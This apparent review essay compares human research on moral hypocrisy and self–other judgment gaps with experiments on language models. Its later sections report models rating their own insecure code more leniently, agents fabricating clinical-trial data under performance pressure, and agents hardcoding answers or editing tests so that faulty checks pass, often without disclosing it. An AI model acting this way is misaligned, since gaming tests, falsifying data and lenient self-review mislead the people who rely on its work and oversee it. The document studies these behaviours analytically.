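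In the early 1970s the psychologists Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett gave a reason to expect this mistake. According to their actor–observer hypothesis, people tend to explain their own behaviour by the situation and other people's behaviour by character. Anna says she filed late because of what her manager told her, while Ben says it was because she is careless. This happens partly because actors know more about their own history and intentions than observers do, and partly because actors look at their surroundings while observers look at the actor.

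Observers can make this mistake even when they reason well. In a review of research on how people explain behaviour, Gilbert describes a basic rule: if a strong enough outside force was pushing someone towards an act, one should not conclude that they were disposed to do it. In one of his examples, a basketball player misses a free throw, perhaps because he shoots badly or because the lighting was poor. A spectator who doesn't know about the lighting can follow the rule correctly and still blame the player.

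For decades psychologists treated the asymmetry as settled, and one called it "robust and quite general" in 1976. In 2006 Bertram Malle published a meta-analysis of 173 studies from 113 articles. According to Malle and Knobe's summary, the average d was between −0.015 and 0.095, depending on the method of calculation. Even an effect of 0.095 is so small that, by the formula used above for the 2007 experiment, a researcher would need about 1,700 people per group to detect it reliably.

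Malle's near-zero average combines two effects that cancel out. For negative events, people explained their own behaviour more by the situation and others' more by character. For positive events the pattern reversed, so people took credit for their own successes and attributed other people's to circumstances. The asymmetry seen for negative events also appeared when the events were hypothetical and when actor and observer knew each other well, among other special conditions.

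The split between good and bad events is hard to explain by information alone. Anna knows the circumstances behind her good deeds as well as those behind her bad ones, so if only that knowledge mattered, she should explain both by the situation. The reversal looks more like self-flattery. An innocent explanation is still possible. People usually intend good outcomes and don't intend bad ones, so someone whose plan went wrong knows that something other than his intentions must have contributed. This works for accidents and failures, but much less well for someone who deliberately gave himself the easy task.

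Explaining an act is also different from judging it, since a person can blame his own lateness entirely on circumstances and still think it was wrong. So Malle's result bears on the double standard only indirectly. It gives some support to the idea that observers of bad behaviour give circumstances less weight than actors do, and it makes it unlikely that this comes from a general difference between the actor's and the observer's points of view.

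### How offenders and victims tell the story

For *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict* (1990), the psychologist Roy Baumeister and two colleagues asked people to write about a time when somebody had angered them and a time when they had angered somebody else. Because the same people wrote both accounts, the differences between the accounts cannot come from victims being nicer people than offenders.

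As offenders, people described what they had done as understandable and gave reasons for it. They treated the incident as closed, with no lasting effects. As victims, they found the other person's behaviour arbitrary or incomprehensible, and saw it as part of a longer history of harm and grievance. Offenders were also more likely to mention that they had apologised or felt regret.

Baumeister and his colleagues suggested how some of this could arise without dishonesty. Suppose someone interrupts a coworker in four meetings and the coworker says nothing, then loses his temper the fifth time. The coworker is responding to five interruptions. The interrupter, who never learned that the first four had annoyed him, sees an outburst over one interruption and thinks it excessive. Here the coworker, as the observer of the interruptions, has the private information, and it makes the interruptions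 look worse.

However, each person's two stories were about different incidents, and someone asked for an occasion when he angered another person may choose a mild one. Later research on children partly eases this concern. Wainryb, Brehl and Matwin (2005), in *Being Hurt and Hurting Others*, collected one story about hurting someone and one about being hurt from each of 112 children and adolescents, aged about 5 to 16. The two kinds of story were equally long and detailed and described similar kinds of harm, but they still differed in other ways. Research of this type has also found that stories about hurting someone shift between the teller's viewpoint and the victim's more often than stories about being hurt, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that offenders simply leave the victim out.

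A better control is to give everyone the same account of an incident, so that nobody has private knowledge of it. In *The Construction of Victim and Perpetrator Memories* (1997), Arlene Stillwell and Baumeister had people read a story while identifying with either the offender or the victim, and retell it in their own words. Control participants read it without taking a side.

The accounts diverged anyway. Those who identified with the offender played up mitigating circumstances and his kind acts, and left out facts that showed how serious the offence was or how responsible he was for it. Those who identified with the victim emphasized how serious the offence was and played down what the offender had done to make amends. Both sides distorted the story about equally, and significantly more than the control participants did, mostly by leaving out inconvenient facts. The pattern held in three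 experiments, including one in which people retold the story again after three to five days and one in which the researchers asked some participants to be as accurate as possible.

Comparison with the control group, which served as a neutral baseline, shows that both the offender's and the victim's accounts can depart from a neutral one. But victims differ from ordinary observers. The people who watched a confederate take the easy task in the 2007 study had lost nothing by it, and they may have been more like the control group than the victims. Stillwell and Baumeister also did not measure how wrong people thought the act was. Their experiments show most clearly that offenders and victims can come to have different information after the act. Someone who hears about an offence only from the offender will judge it without knowing the worst facts.

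Ratings can also diverge when everyone reads the same text. In *I and My Friends are Good People*, about 210 people read a short story about rude behaviour and imagined themselves as either the rude person or the victim. Those who imagined being rude rated the behaviour more favourably (4.52 against 3.74, d = 0.39) and saw its cause as more temporary (8.71 against 7.03, d = 0.59). They were only slightly more inclined to blame the situation, and that difference could be chance (p = .084). So they thought they had acted out of character, while the victims were more inclined to think the stranger would do it again.

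Judging my own act more leniently than the same act by someone else may be less biased than it looks. When I read that "you" snapped at a stranger, I know that I rarely do such things, but when I read that someone else did, I don't know how often they do. Readers given the same words therefore don't have the same information, because each adds what they know about themselves.

People might even distort their memories while honestly trying to reconstruct what they did. Someone who can't remember exactly how much money he gave away might reason that he believes in giving half, so he probably gave about half. *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* (2020) tests this idea. If people fill gaps in memory with what they consider fair, those who gave less than their own standard should remember giving more than they did, and those who gave more should remember giving less. Only the first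 group misremembered. In two experiments, with 69 and 207 people who had exceeded their own standard, the errors towards that standard were close to zero (d below 0.001 and d = 0.04). The larger sample was big enough to usually detect an effect of about d = 0.2.

The information an actor works from partly depends on what he would like to be true. This makes it hard to tell how much of the gap between his verdict and an observer's comes from knowledge and how much from motive. He may judge his act fairly on the facts he remembers but have forgotten others.

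### Judging similar cases differently for good reason

Another defence of apparent hypocrites is that people with the same facts may honestly disagree about whether two cases are alike. *The Rational Hypocrite*, a 2011 conference paper by Rai and Holyoak, begins with President George W. Bush's decision to commute the prison sentence of Lewis "Scooter" Libby, an official in his administration convicted of obstructing justice. Bush called the sentence excessive, although his administration was pressing for mandatory minimum sentences for everyone else. Critics saw a double standard, but Bush may sincerely have thought that Libby's motives and record made his case different.

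Rai and Holyoak compare accusing someone of hypocrisy to making a slippery slope argument, in which a person claims that allowing one thing will lead to allowing another. Such arguments are stronger when the two things are similar. Legalising cocaine seems more likely to lead to legal heroin than legalising marijuana does, because cocaine is more like heroin. Accusing someone of hypocrisy also means claiming that two cases are alike, in that they belong in the same category and should be treated the same way. A person who puts them in different categories can treat them differently without contradicting himself. For example, a critic might call it hypocritical to support both abortion rights and a ban on drinking during pregnancy, since both concern a woman's control over her body. A supporter of both can answer that having to continue a pregnancy is a far greater burden on a woman than having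 to give up alcohol for the same months.

In their first experiment, 59 volunteers recruited online each read two short stories. In one, an embezzler's lawyer asks the judge for two years instead of the mandatory five, and the other convicts have committed either similar financial crimes or violent ones. In the other, a law forbids alcohol during pregnancy but permits caffeine, and the harm from caffeine is either direct and serious or indirect and slight. Participants rated how hypocritical the unequal treatment would be, from 1 to 7. The ratings averaged 4.54 when the cases were similar and 3.27 when they were not.

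The second experiment kept the crime the same and varied what the decision-maker stood to gain. A governor who had strongly supported mandatory sentences could shorten the sentence of James, a drunk driver who had killed a homeless man. The average hypocrisy rating was 5.64 among the 22 people who read that James's family was very rich and would probably become large donors, and 3.58 among the 24 who read that the family was not (d of about 1.1).

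Rai and Holyoak interpret both results using Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change one's confidence in a hypothesis. An observer who learns that the governor shortened the sentence has two hypotheses. Either the governor honestly thinks James's case is different, or he thinks it is like the others and is making an exception anyway. Suppose the observer starts out undecided. He reckons that a governor who honestly sees a difference would shorten the sentence 60% of the time, whatever the family's wealth, and that one who doesn't would do it 5% of the time for a poor family and 40% of the time for a generous rich one. The probability of hypocrisy is then

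5 / (5 + 60) ≈ 8% for the poor family

40 / (40 + 60) = 40% for the rich family

Similarity between the cases changes the observer's starting estimate. If James's case looked so much like the others that the observer thought it only 20% likely that the governor honestly saw a difference, the figure for the rich family would rise to (0.8 × 40) / (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60) ≈ 73%.

The numbers are invented, but they show that it can be reasonable to suspect someone more because he gains from an exception. But the first experiment changed both how alike the cases looked and how much harm they did, so it can't show which mattered. In the second, some participants may simply have disliked seeing a rich family get its way. A version in which the family was rich but had no interest in politics would have separated resentment from suspicion of the governor.

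A larger problem is that both experiments are about accusers. They show that people accuse others of hypocrisy less readily when two cases differ, but not that people are lenient towards themselves because they have honestly noticed a difference. Rai and Holyoak recognise this. They suggest that real hypocrites might adjust their beliefs about how similar two cases are, and leave that question to future studies.

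That possibility undermines the defence, because any two acts differ in some respect, and a person who wants an exemption can always find a difference after he has acted. Someone who takes the easy task may then remember that he slept badly. This may be true, but it excuses him only if he would have accepted the same excuse from a stranger, and it explains his choice only if he had it in mind when he chose. It is also a sign of invention if the differences he notices nearly always favour him, since a person who sorts cases honestly should sometimes notice differences that count against him. That pattern needs an explanation, just as it did with the people who misremembered only when their memory was embarrassing.

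Bayes' rule also applies to one's own case. If an observer should be more suspicious of a governor who gains from an exception, then a governor who gains from an exception he believes is justified should trust his own judgment less. A fully rational hypocrite would do this, but the experiments give no evidence that people do.

### What must be equal before a gap counts

Anna's late report shows how much a researcher has to control. Simply having Anna tell Ben about the waiver is not enough, because Ben may doubt her. Suppose that everyone who has permission says so, and that 30% of those without it claim to have it. Ben started at 10%, so after hearing Anna's claim he should put the chance that it is true at

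0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 27%

and his rating falls only from 4.6 to about 3.9. He has heard everything relevant and applies the same standard as Anna, but she knows that she is telling the truth. The researcher has to tell him herself, or show him the manager's message.

It also matters when the actor learned a fact. Suppose the manager waived the deadline on Saturday, after Anna had already missed it. On Monday both she and Ben know about the waiver, and both may judge the lateness harmless. But on Friday she believed she was breaking a rule. Her mild verdict on Monday rests on a fact she learned after she acted, so it doesn't show whether she recognised the norm. Ben needs to know what Anna knew on Friday and, if he is judging her conduct, that she didn't yet have permission.

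Ben's judgment may also reflect circumstances beyond the act itself. He may know that the company lost a client because of the late report, which Anna could not have foreseen. He may remember three earlier late reports, or he may be a victim himself because he had to stay at work on Friday evening waiting for this one. Anna and Ben should also answer the same question, since "How wrong was it to file late?" and "How unreliable is Anna?" can reasonably get different answers.

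Once these things match, one can divide the measured gap:

self–other gap = (severity from uninformed observers − severity from informed observers) + (severity from informed observers − severity from the actor)

If uninformed observers rate Anna's act 4.7, observers who know everything she knew rate it 2, and she rates it 1, the gap between her and the uninformed observers is 3.7 points. Missing information accounts for 2.7 of those points, and only the remaining point could reflect a double standard.

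Valdesolo and DeSteno's 2007 study had no group of informed observers, so they could not divide the gap between people's judgments of themselves and of others in this way. Their 2008 finding on memorising digits does not settle the matter either, because the task may have stopped people from inventing excuses or from recalling reasons they really had.

Scenario studies control information better, since every reader gets the same excuses. Weiss and Burgmer found a near-zero gap between judgments of self and stranger, as one would expect if earlier gaps came largely from missing information, but Pu and colleagues did find a gap with imagined wrongs. Missing facts about the act are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although readers in both studies could still draw on private knowledge of their own character.

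The 2025 electric-shock experiment by Contreras-Huerta and colleagues comes closest to the design needed for real acts, because its participants judged others on choices they had faced themselves. If half of them had instead rated their own choices after the same delay, both groups would have had nearly the same facts about the act, and everyone would have known what it was like to be tempted.

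## Experiments on language models that judge their own and others' actions

Experiments on language models can give the actor and the observer exactly the same text, a control that most experiments on people lack. In 2024, Nunes and colleagues used the term "moral hypocrisy" for a different inconsistency in language models. According to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), they found gaps between models' abstract principles and their judgments of concrete cases. The models only make judgments in that comparison, so it shows neither a gap between words and deeds nor a double standard. Later experiments have looked for both.

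### The same code in two places

When someone chats with a language model, the context consists of turns, and markers in the text show which turns are the user's and which are the model's own. Khullar and colleagues used these turns to vary whose work a piece of code appears to be. They asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate patches, which are proposed changes to a program, for correctness or security risk on a ten-point scale. They used three formats:

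- In the baseline, the patch is in the user's turn, normally with no author named.
- In the previous-turn format, the patch is in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asks the model to rate it.
- In the same-turn format, the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.

Models tended to rate the same patch as more correct and less risky when it appeared in their own turn of the conversation. In one test, this placement made them five times more likely to approve an insecure patch. Every model showed the effect, though some did not show it on every task.

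Telling the models who wrote a patch had very little effect on their ratings. For insecure patches in the baseline format, Khullar and colleagues compared prompts that named the model itself, another model, or nobody as the author. Each model's average ratings were usually within half a point of each other. The bias therefore came from implicit attribution, through the patch's position in the conversation, rather than from explicit attribution. One possible reason is that a model cannot check a claim that it wrote something, whereas a patch in its own turn looks like its own work.

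In these results, the gap comes almost entirely from models' leniency toward work that appears to be their own. They rated a patch about the same whether the prompt attributed it to another model or named no author, so they were not being unduly harsh on others. Valdesolo and DeSteno's experiments could not separate leniency toward oneself from harshness toward others.

Researchers can run tests to see which patches fix faults in real software, so they can check a model's ratings of patches against a right answer. Khullar and colleagues used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, counting ties as half. AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, so the ratings put about one pair in 100 in the wrong order. It fell to 0.92 in the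 previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format, which means about 8 and 11 pairs in 100 were in the wrong order.

Ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, which made the two harder to tell apart. The larger rise could look like an excuse for bad work, but working patches may already have scored near the top of the scale, leaving them little room to rise.

### Does the model have to have done the work?

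Khullar and colleagues also put one model's patch into another model's turn, as though the second model had written it. In the coding tests, the leniency then shrank or vanished. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated code by GPT-5, for example, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both self-attributing formats. The bias was strongest when a model rated something it had just produced.

This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that a follow-up question is a gentler prompt than a request to review a patch, because a gentler prompt should have raised the ratings of anyone's code. The models seem to respond to some feature of their own output, but the experiments do not show which one. Earlier research that Khullar and colleagues cite found that models favour their own text when they choose between several answers, perhaps because its wording is familiar. This preference can be harmless, since a strong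 model's answer may be the best one. Here the model rates the same action in each format, so the quality of the work cannot explain the difference.

Developers often test a model as a reviewer on a fixed set of examples that it did not write. Such a test would miss most of this bias, so the developers would expect the model to catch more of its own mistakes than it does.

The results outside coding are less clear. In some tests, models rated the risk of actions on a computer, such as handling email. Individual ratings sometimes moved across the whole scale. For example, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a disclosure of confidential documents 9 or 10 for risk in the baseline and 0 when the disclosure appeared to be its own. Shifts in the opposite direction also occurred, but five to ten times less often. Models also showed some leniency toward computer actions they had not taken themselves.

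When the models judged the harmfulness of fixed essays by others, three of the ten were more lenient on average if an essay appeared to be their own, by at most 0.74 points. The other seven were harsher, by up to 2.42 points for Gemma 3 27B. This harshness resembles hypercrisy in people. Khullar and colleagues write that shifts in the models' favour were more common in this test, which fits the averages only if the unfavourable shifts were fewer but larger.

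They acknowledge that their tasks were simple and short. Real agents can work through many turns, and a program may replace the earlier part of a long context with a summary. The model may then no longer see its own action in its original form.

### Roles and explanations of failure

A prompt can also assign a role. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models explain failures as the actor–observer hypothesis predicts. They had GPT-5.1 write 200 records of failed tasks in which the cause was deliberately unclear. In one, a program timed out, and the cause could have been either a slow server or the agent's bad configuration. Half of the failures involved an agent and a human user, and half involved two agents, one that planned and one that carried out the plan.

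Each model read each record twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside auditor. Each time, it had to choose between an internal cause, meaning the agent's own fault, and an external one. The table shows how often the answer changed with the role, out of 100 records of each type. "Expected" means that the model blamed circumstances when it was the agent and blamed the agent when it was the auditor, and "reverse" means the opposite.

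| Model | User and agent: expected | User and agent: reverse | Two agents: expected | Two agents: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 23 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 1 | 23 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17 | 1 | 23 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 2 | 31 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 4 | 29 | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 18 | 3 | 25 | 4 |

Some of these changes are probably noise, since a model can give different answers to the same ambiguous question. But noise should produce as many reversals as expected changes. Between two agents, the six models averaged about 26 expected changes and 5.5 reversals per 100 records, so the role shifted blame in roughly 20 of every 100 cases. With a human user, it did so in about 15.

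Li, Wu and colleagues conclude that more capable models show the bias less, based on GPT-5.1 showing the expected pattern in only 5 of the records with a human user. But GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in both roles in 94 of those records, which left little room for a difference between roles. In the records with two agents, it shifted blame in the expected direction as often as GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini did. GPT-5.1 also wrote the records, which may have affected its answers.

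These results don't necessarily conflict with the finding that naming the author has little effect, because the two experiments used different instructions. Khullar and colleagues added a statement about authorship to a request for a rating, while Li, Wu and colleagues told the model to adopt a point of view. A model that answers as the agent may be imitating how people in that position talk. Like the human research on actors and observers, the experiment by Li, Wu and colleagues also measured judgments about causes, not wrongness.

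### Condemning a judgment that the model makes itself

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested whether a model condemns a person for reasoning the way the model itself does. They repeated 2019 experiments in which Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji found that people use statistics about men's and women's occupations and then call others sexist for doing so. They tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the February 2025 version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and collected 840 responses from each in the main study.

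In each session, the model first considered a man and a woman, one a pilot and the other a flight attendant. It estimated how likely each was to be the pilot, both before and after learning that one of them had talked to air traffic control. After some unrelated questions, it learned that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and that "Person X" thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. It then rated how intelligent, accurate, fair and just this statement was, from 1 to 7.

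Both models at first judged the man more likely to be the pilot, and more strongly than people did. Both then rated Person X harshly. GPT-4o's median rating was 2 on all four qualities and Claude's was 1, while the human medians in the 2019 experiment were between 3 and 4. Claude gave the lowest possible rating for fairness and justice every time. In a separate pilot study, the models also had money to share with Person X. Claude gave nothing when Person X thought the man more likely to be a doctor and 15 cents when Person X thought the two equally likely, while GPT-4o gave about 15 cents either way.

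One objection is that the model may condemn someone who says the man is more likely to be a doctor because it reasonably suspects that the person is relying on prejudice rather than statistics. Or it may just have learned that such remarks are taboo. Vitali and Banaji reply that the model had just made a parallel judgment in the same session, so its output contradicts itself whatever the reason for the condemnation.

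The reply depends on the two judgments being parallel, and the models' own numbers suggest that they are not. In a related study of a doctor and a nurse, both models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0% in at least 99% of responses. If that is right, anyone who performed surgery is a doctor. Suppose that before the surgery a man has a 70% chance of being the doctor and a woman 30%, and that half of all doctors perform surgery. By Bayes' rule, the chance that each is a doctor after performing surgery is

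man: (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0) = 100%

woman: (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0) = 100%

According to these beliefs, Person X is wrong. When asked the same question in another pilot study, both models answered in all 210 responses that the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors. They favoured the man only when they had no information distinguishing the two people, while Person X still favoured him after evidence that the models treated as decisive. This makes it more reasonable to suspect Person X of prejudice.

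The case is different for human participants, who tended to think that some nurses perform surgery. If 5% of nurses do, the same calculation gives about 96% for the man and 81% for the woman, so Person X is right. Yet 93% of people in the original experiment also answered "equally likely". The inconsistency is therefore clearer in people than in the models, although the models gave harsher ratings. A better test for models would have Person X look at an unknown man and woman and give exactly the estimate the model had given.

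Models may also infer motives differently from people. Wu and Dreher (2026, *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*) asked five models about a doctor who reported or ignored fraudulent billing. The models ranked the doctor's character in broadly the same way as people, but saw the doctor who reported the fraud as more helpful and less hostile than people did. We therefore cannot assume that a model condemns somebody for the same reasons a person would.

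### Breaking a rule and condemning the run afterwards

Other experiments compare what a model does with what it says is right. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, placed twelve models in 40 simulated workplaces, each with two versions of the instructions. Each agent had rules to follow and a performance target that was hard or impossible to reach honestly. In one case, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but found only 30. It decided, without evidence, that the laboratory results of another 25 were probably data entry errors, and replaced them with invented values.

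Four models then scored the record of each run from 0 to 5, where 3 or more meant an intentional violation, and no model's score counted towards the verdict on its own runs. Violations ranged from none for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% of runs for Grok 4.20. The researchers also gave each model the records of its own violations in the role of a judge. The share that it identified as unethical varied:

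| Model | Violating runs | Condemned by the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 23 | 95.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 20 | 95.0% |
| Grok-4.20 | 49 | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29 | 89.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 35 | 88.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 27 | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 35 | 71.4% |
| Minimax-M2.7 | 28 | 67.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 12 | 66.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 23 | 60.9% |

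The models condemned 247 of their 298 violating runs, or 83%. This is the closest counterpart in these experiments to the story of the edited tests. It is also the result expected from Khullar and colleagues' baseline, where models that reviewed work in a fresh context judged it severely.

The result shows a gap between what the models say and what they do, but it does not measure a double standard. Measuring one would require knowing how often each model condemns the same violations by other models. A model that condemns 83% of violations, whether its own or another model's, applies one standard. It would also help to know how often each model wrongly condemns its own honest runs, because a judge that objects to nearly everything will catch nearly every violation.

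Li, Fung and colleagues checked whether models favour themselves as judges. Including the four panel models' scores of their own runs would have changed the verdict on only 6 of those 318 runs. But adding one score to three others seldom changes the median, so this check could miss a good deal of leniency. No human checked the models' scores.

### How often do models act against their own judgment?

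The agents in these workplaces were always under pressure, so the benchmark cannot show how much of the gap the pressure caused. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) pairs each scenario with a matched version without the temptation. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office and must report the average waiting time in the emergency room. It is 38 minutes, and a time below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for her job. The model, acting as Dana, chooses from a short menu of options. In a separate call, it reads the same facts about Dana in the third person and says which option is right. The matched version leaves out the bonus and the threat to her job.

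The main test used OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model. In the hospital scenario, it consistently judged that Dana should report 38 minutes, but when acting as Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts. Overall, the model took an action it had judged wrong in 19% of scenarios, compared with 10% when the temptation was removed and 58% when it was instructed to take the wrong action.

Reblitz-Richardson kept mostly scenarios in which the model sometimes broke the rule and sometimes did not, because the others could not show a change. The 0.19 is therefore not the general rate at which the model acts against its own judgment. The difference due to temptation is also uncertain. It was 0.10 on the 100 scenarios where he could compare both versions, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.19. A second measure, the probability that the model assigned to the wrong option, gave a more precise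 estimate of 0.054, with an interval from 0.021 to 0.086.

The second measure also shows a gap between acting and judging with nothing at stake:

| | Acting | Judging | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With temptation | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Without temptation | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Two thirds of the difference therefore remained when there was nothing to gain. One reason is that the model reasoned in writing before it judged but had to act immediately. When it had to answer with a single letter both when judging and when acting, the difference without temptation shrank to 0.055. Addressing the model as the person in the situation makes it somewhat more likely to choose the wrong option, even when it has nothing to gain.

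Unstable judgments could also create a gap, since a model whose answers vary will sometimes contradict itself by chance. Rewording the question changed which option OLMo-3 called right in 30% of scenarios. Reblitz-Richardson therefore looked separately at the 67 scenarios in which OLMo-3 gave the same answer to four wordings. The effect of temptation on the second measure was larger there, at 0.079, whereas one would expect it to be smaller if unstable judgments had caused it.

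The gap does not appear in every model. On a wider set of 586 scenarios, temptation widened the difference between acting and judging by 0.018 for OLMo-3 and 0.028 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It had no detectable effect on Tulu 3, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B, although all three changed their choices when ordered to break the rule. GPT-OSS-20B normally reasons before answering but could not in this test. Tulu 3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started from the same trained network and differ only in later training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. This later training can therefore determine whether a model has the gap.

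These models were small and chose from fixed lists of options. The benchmark by Li, Fung and colleagues used larger models and let them choose their own actions, but had no version without pressure. Nobody has yet combined the two designs.

### What reduces the differences

If haste caused these differences, more reasoning should reduce them, but it apparently does not reduce the double standard. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned before it rated the harmfulness of code, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce its leniency toward its own patches.

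Reasoning before acting did help in Reblitz-Richardson's experiments. He asked the two models with a gap to consider what was at stake before choosing, and compared this with having them restate the situation at similar length. The probability of the wrong option fell by 0.077 for OLMo-3, which seldom finished reasoning within the limit, and by 0.350 for Llama-3.1, which usually did. Simply naming the relevant norm produced about a third of the effect on OLMo-3. The two findings are compatible because the models reasoned before the act in one case and after it in the other, with the act already in the context.

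Assigning opposed roles is not a reliable remedy either. Li, Wu and colleagues took failures with known causes, from answering financial questions and querying databases, and asked models to diagnose each one both as a defensive agent and as a critical reviewer. Compared with a single diagnosis, this made GLM-4.6 slightly less accurate and two other models somewhat more accurate.

The researchers then trained a small model, ReTAS, to state a first reaction, challenge it against the evidence and reconcile the two. On the financial questions, its diagnosis changed with the role in 12.4% of cases, compared with 18.1% to 52.7% for three models without this training. It was also more accurate, at 71.2% against 54.9% for the best of them. On the databases the improvement was smaller. The diagnosis changed in 21.9% of cases, against 25.0% for the best model without the training. ReTAS had an advantage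 because it had trained on the same kinds of task. Since the prompts described one role as defensive, a model that shifted blame in that role was partly following instructions.

Making a model act in line with its judgment also does not guarantee that it acts better. Reblitz-Richardson used 264 scenarios, written by Claude and GPT models, in which following an approval procedure lets an absent person suffer a loss and openly breaking it prevents the loss. GPT-OSS-20B broke the procedure to protect the person in 140 of 258 usable cases when it had to answer at once, and in 65 after reasoning. Its separately stated judgment agreed with its choice after reasoning in 25 of the 31 cases that could distinguish the two. Reblitz-Richardson read ten of the scenarios himself and chose to protect the person in nine.

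## How to read a model's harsher verdict on another agent's transcript

In the story of the edited tests, the model called the other agent's edits cheating. A developer might reason from there to what the model knew when it edited the tests itself:

1. The model calls the edits cheating when it reads about them.
2. So it can tell that edits of this kind are cheating.
3. The same model made edits of this kind.
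4. So it knew it was cheating when it made them.

Steps 1 to 3 can all be true and step 4 false, because being able to recognise something doesn't mean recognising it at a given moment. Someone who would spot a misspelt word in a colleague's letter may misspell it in his own, because he is looking for mistakes when he reads but thinking about what to say when he writes. Similarly, a request to assess a transcript prompts a model to consider whether the conduct was acceptable, which an instruction to make the tests pass does not do.

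Step 2 is still useful because it shows that the agent had probably learned that people object to editing the tests. A developer therefore has reason to try a reminder before retraining the model.

### Noticing a conflict and noticing a wrong

Evidence for step 4 has to come from the run in which the model acted. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models 20 small programming tasks. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification, so no honest solution could pass all five. They told the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also said that a task would count as accepted when all the tests passed.

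Two Claude models never cheated. The other five cheated in 467 of 600 episodes, usually by changing their program to give the wrong answer the faulty test expected, and otherwise by editing the test file. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7, then judged the reasoning the agents produced while working. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the five that cheated, so it also judged its own episodes, without seeing which model produced them. In 454 of the 467 episodes (97%), both judges found that the agent had noticed the conflict between the test and the specification.

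An agent can notice a conflict without recognizing the norm at stake. In 161 episodes (34%) the agent described what it was doing as cheating, hardcoding or a hack, and in 163 (35%) it wondered whether someone checking the work would catch it. These groups may overlap, so between 35% and 69% of the episodes showed at least one of these signs of norm recognition. The true share may be higher, because two of the five models return only summaries of their reasoning.

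In individual cases, it matters whether the agent thought the act was wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol, considering a trick to satisfy a faulty temperature test, remarked that it "feels like cheating". DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned in another task that "The tests are the source of truth since I can't modify them." DeepSeek had noticed the conflict and resolved it wrongly, but an agent that believes this would not see following the tests as wrong.

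Ozer and Nti also repeated the tasks with an added instruction that the specification takes priority and that reporting a conflict is acceptable. Cheating fell to zero across 280 episodes. They conclude that the original instructions gave a goal and a method but not which took priority, and that five of the models chose the goal. This makes honest misreading more plausible than it first appears. But the new instruction also gave the models permission to fail, so it could have stopped cheating even by an agent that knew what its user wanted.

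*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) offers two reasons to think that models exploit loopholes deliberately. First, models sometimes acknowledge a game's rules in their reasoning and dismiss the legitimate moves before breaking the rules. This is good evidence that they recognize the violation, since the reasoning comes from the same run and precedes the act. Second, a model that has used an exploit once almost always uses it again. Repetition makes an accident unlikely, but it can also result from misunderstanding the rules, as when a child keeps making the same illegal move in a game.

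Evaluators often don't need to settle what an agent knew or intended. The US standards agency NIST (2025) points out that exploiting a loophole spoils a test of a model's abilities if it violates what the evaluator intended, whatever the model intended. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), which tests whether coding agents go beyond what their users authorised, tells its judges to score an unauthorised destructive act, such as deleting a failing test, regardless of motive. A harsh score from such a judge is therefore not a judgment about what the agent knew.

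### A case in which an evaluator asked

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) questioned models directly about conduct much like that in the story. He gave three Claude models programming problems altered so that no correct program could pass the tests, and collected 55 runs in which a model cheated. All 55 final programs contained a special case, meaning extra code that produced the answer the faulty test required.

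After each run, Ghosh gave the same model the whole conversation, took away its tools and told it the task was finished. He then asked it to "Write your final report to the user", covering "what you changed, why, and anything they should know". The model mentioned the special case in all 55 reports. In one, it wrote that the program passed "only because I hard-coded one test input".

The models said much less without the question. In the text they wrote while working, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mentioned the special case in none of their 52 cheating runs, and Haiku 5.5 mentioned it in two of three. But Sonnet and Opus mostly wrote no visible text, so they were not describing their work and leaving out the special case.

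The reports show that these models will disclose a special case when someone invites them to. They do not show what a model noticed when it wrote the code, because it had the code in front of it when it reported and could have described what it saw. Ghosh also did not ask whether the special case was wrong, so the reports contain no verdict to compare with a verdict on another agent.

He did, however, have Sonnet 5.5 judge the runs. It flagged all 55 cheating runs and only 5 of the 202 honest ones. Sonnet had produced 47 of the 55 itself, so the same model cheated and later objected to that conduct when it read the record. It showed no sign of leniency toward its own work, although its detection rate could not differ between authors when it caught every cheating run.

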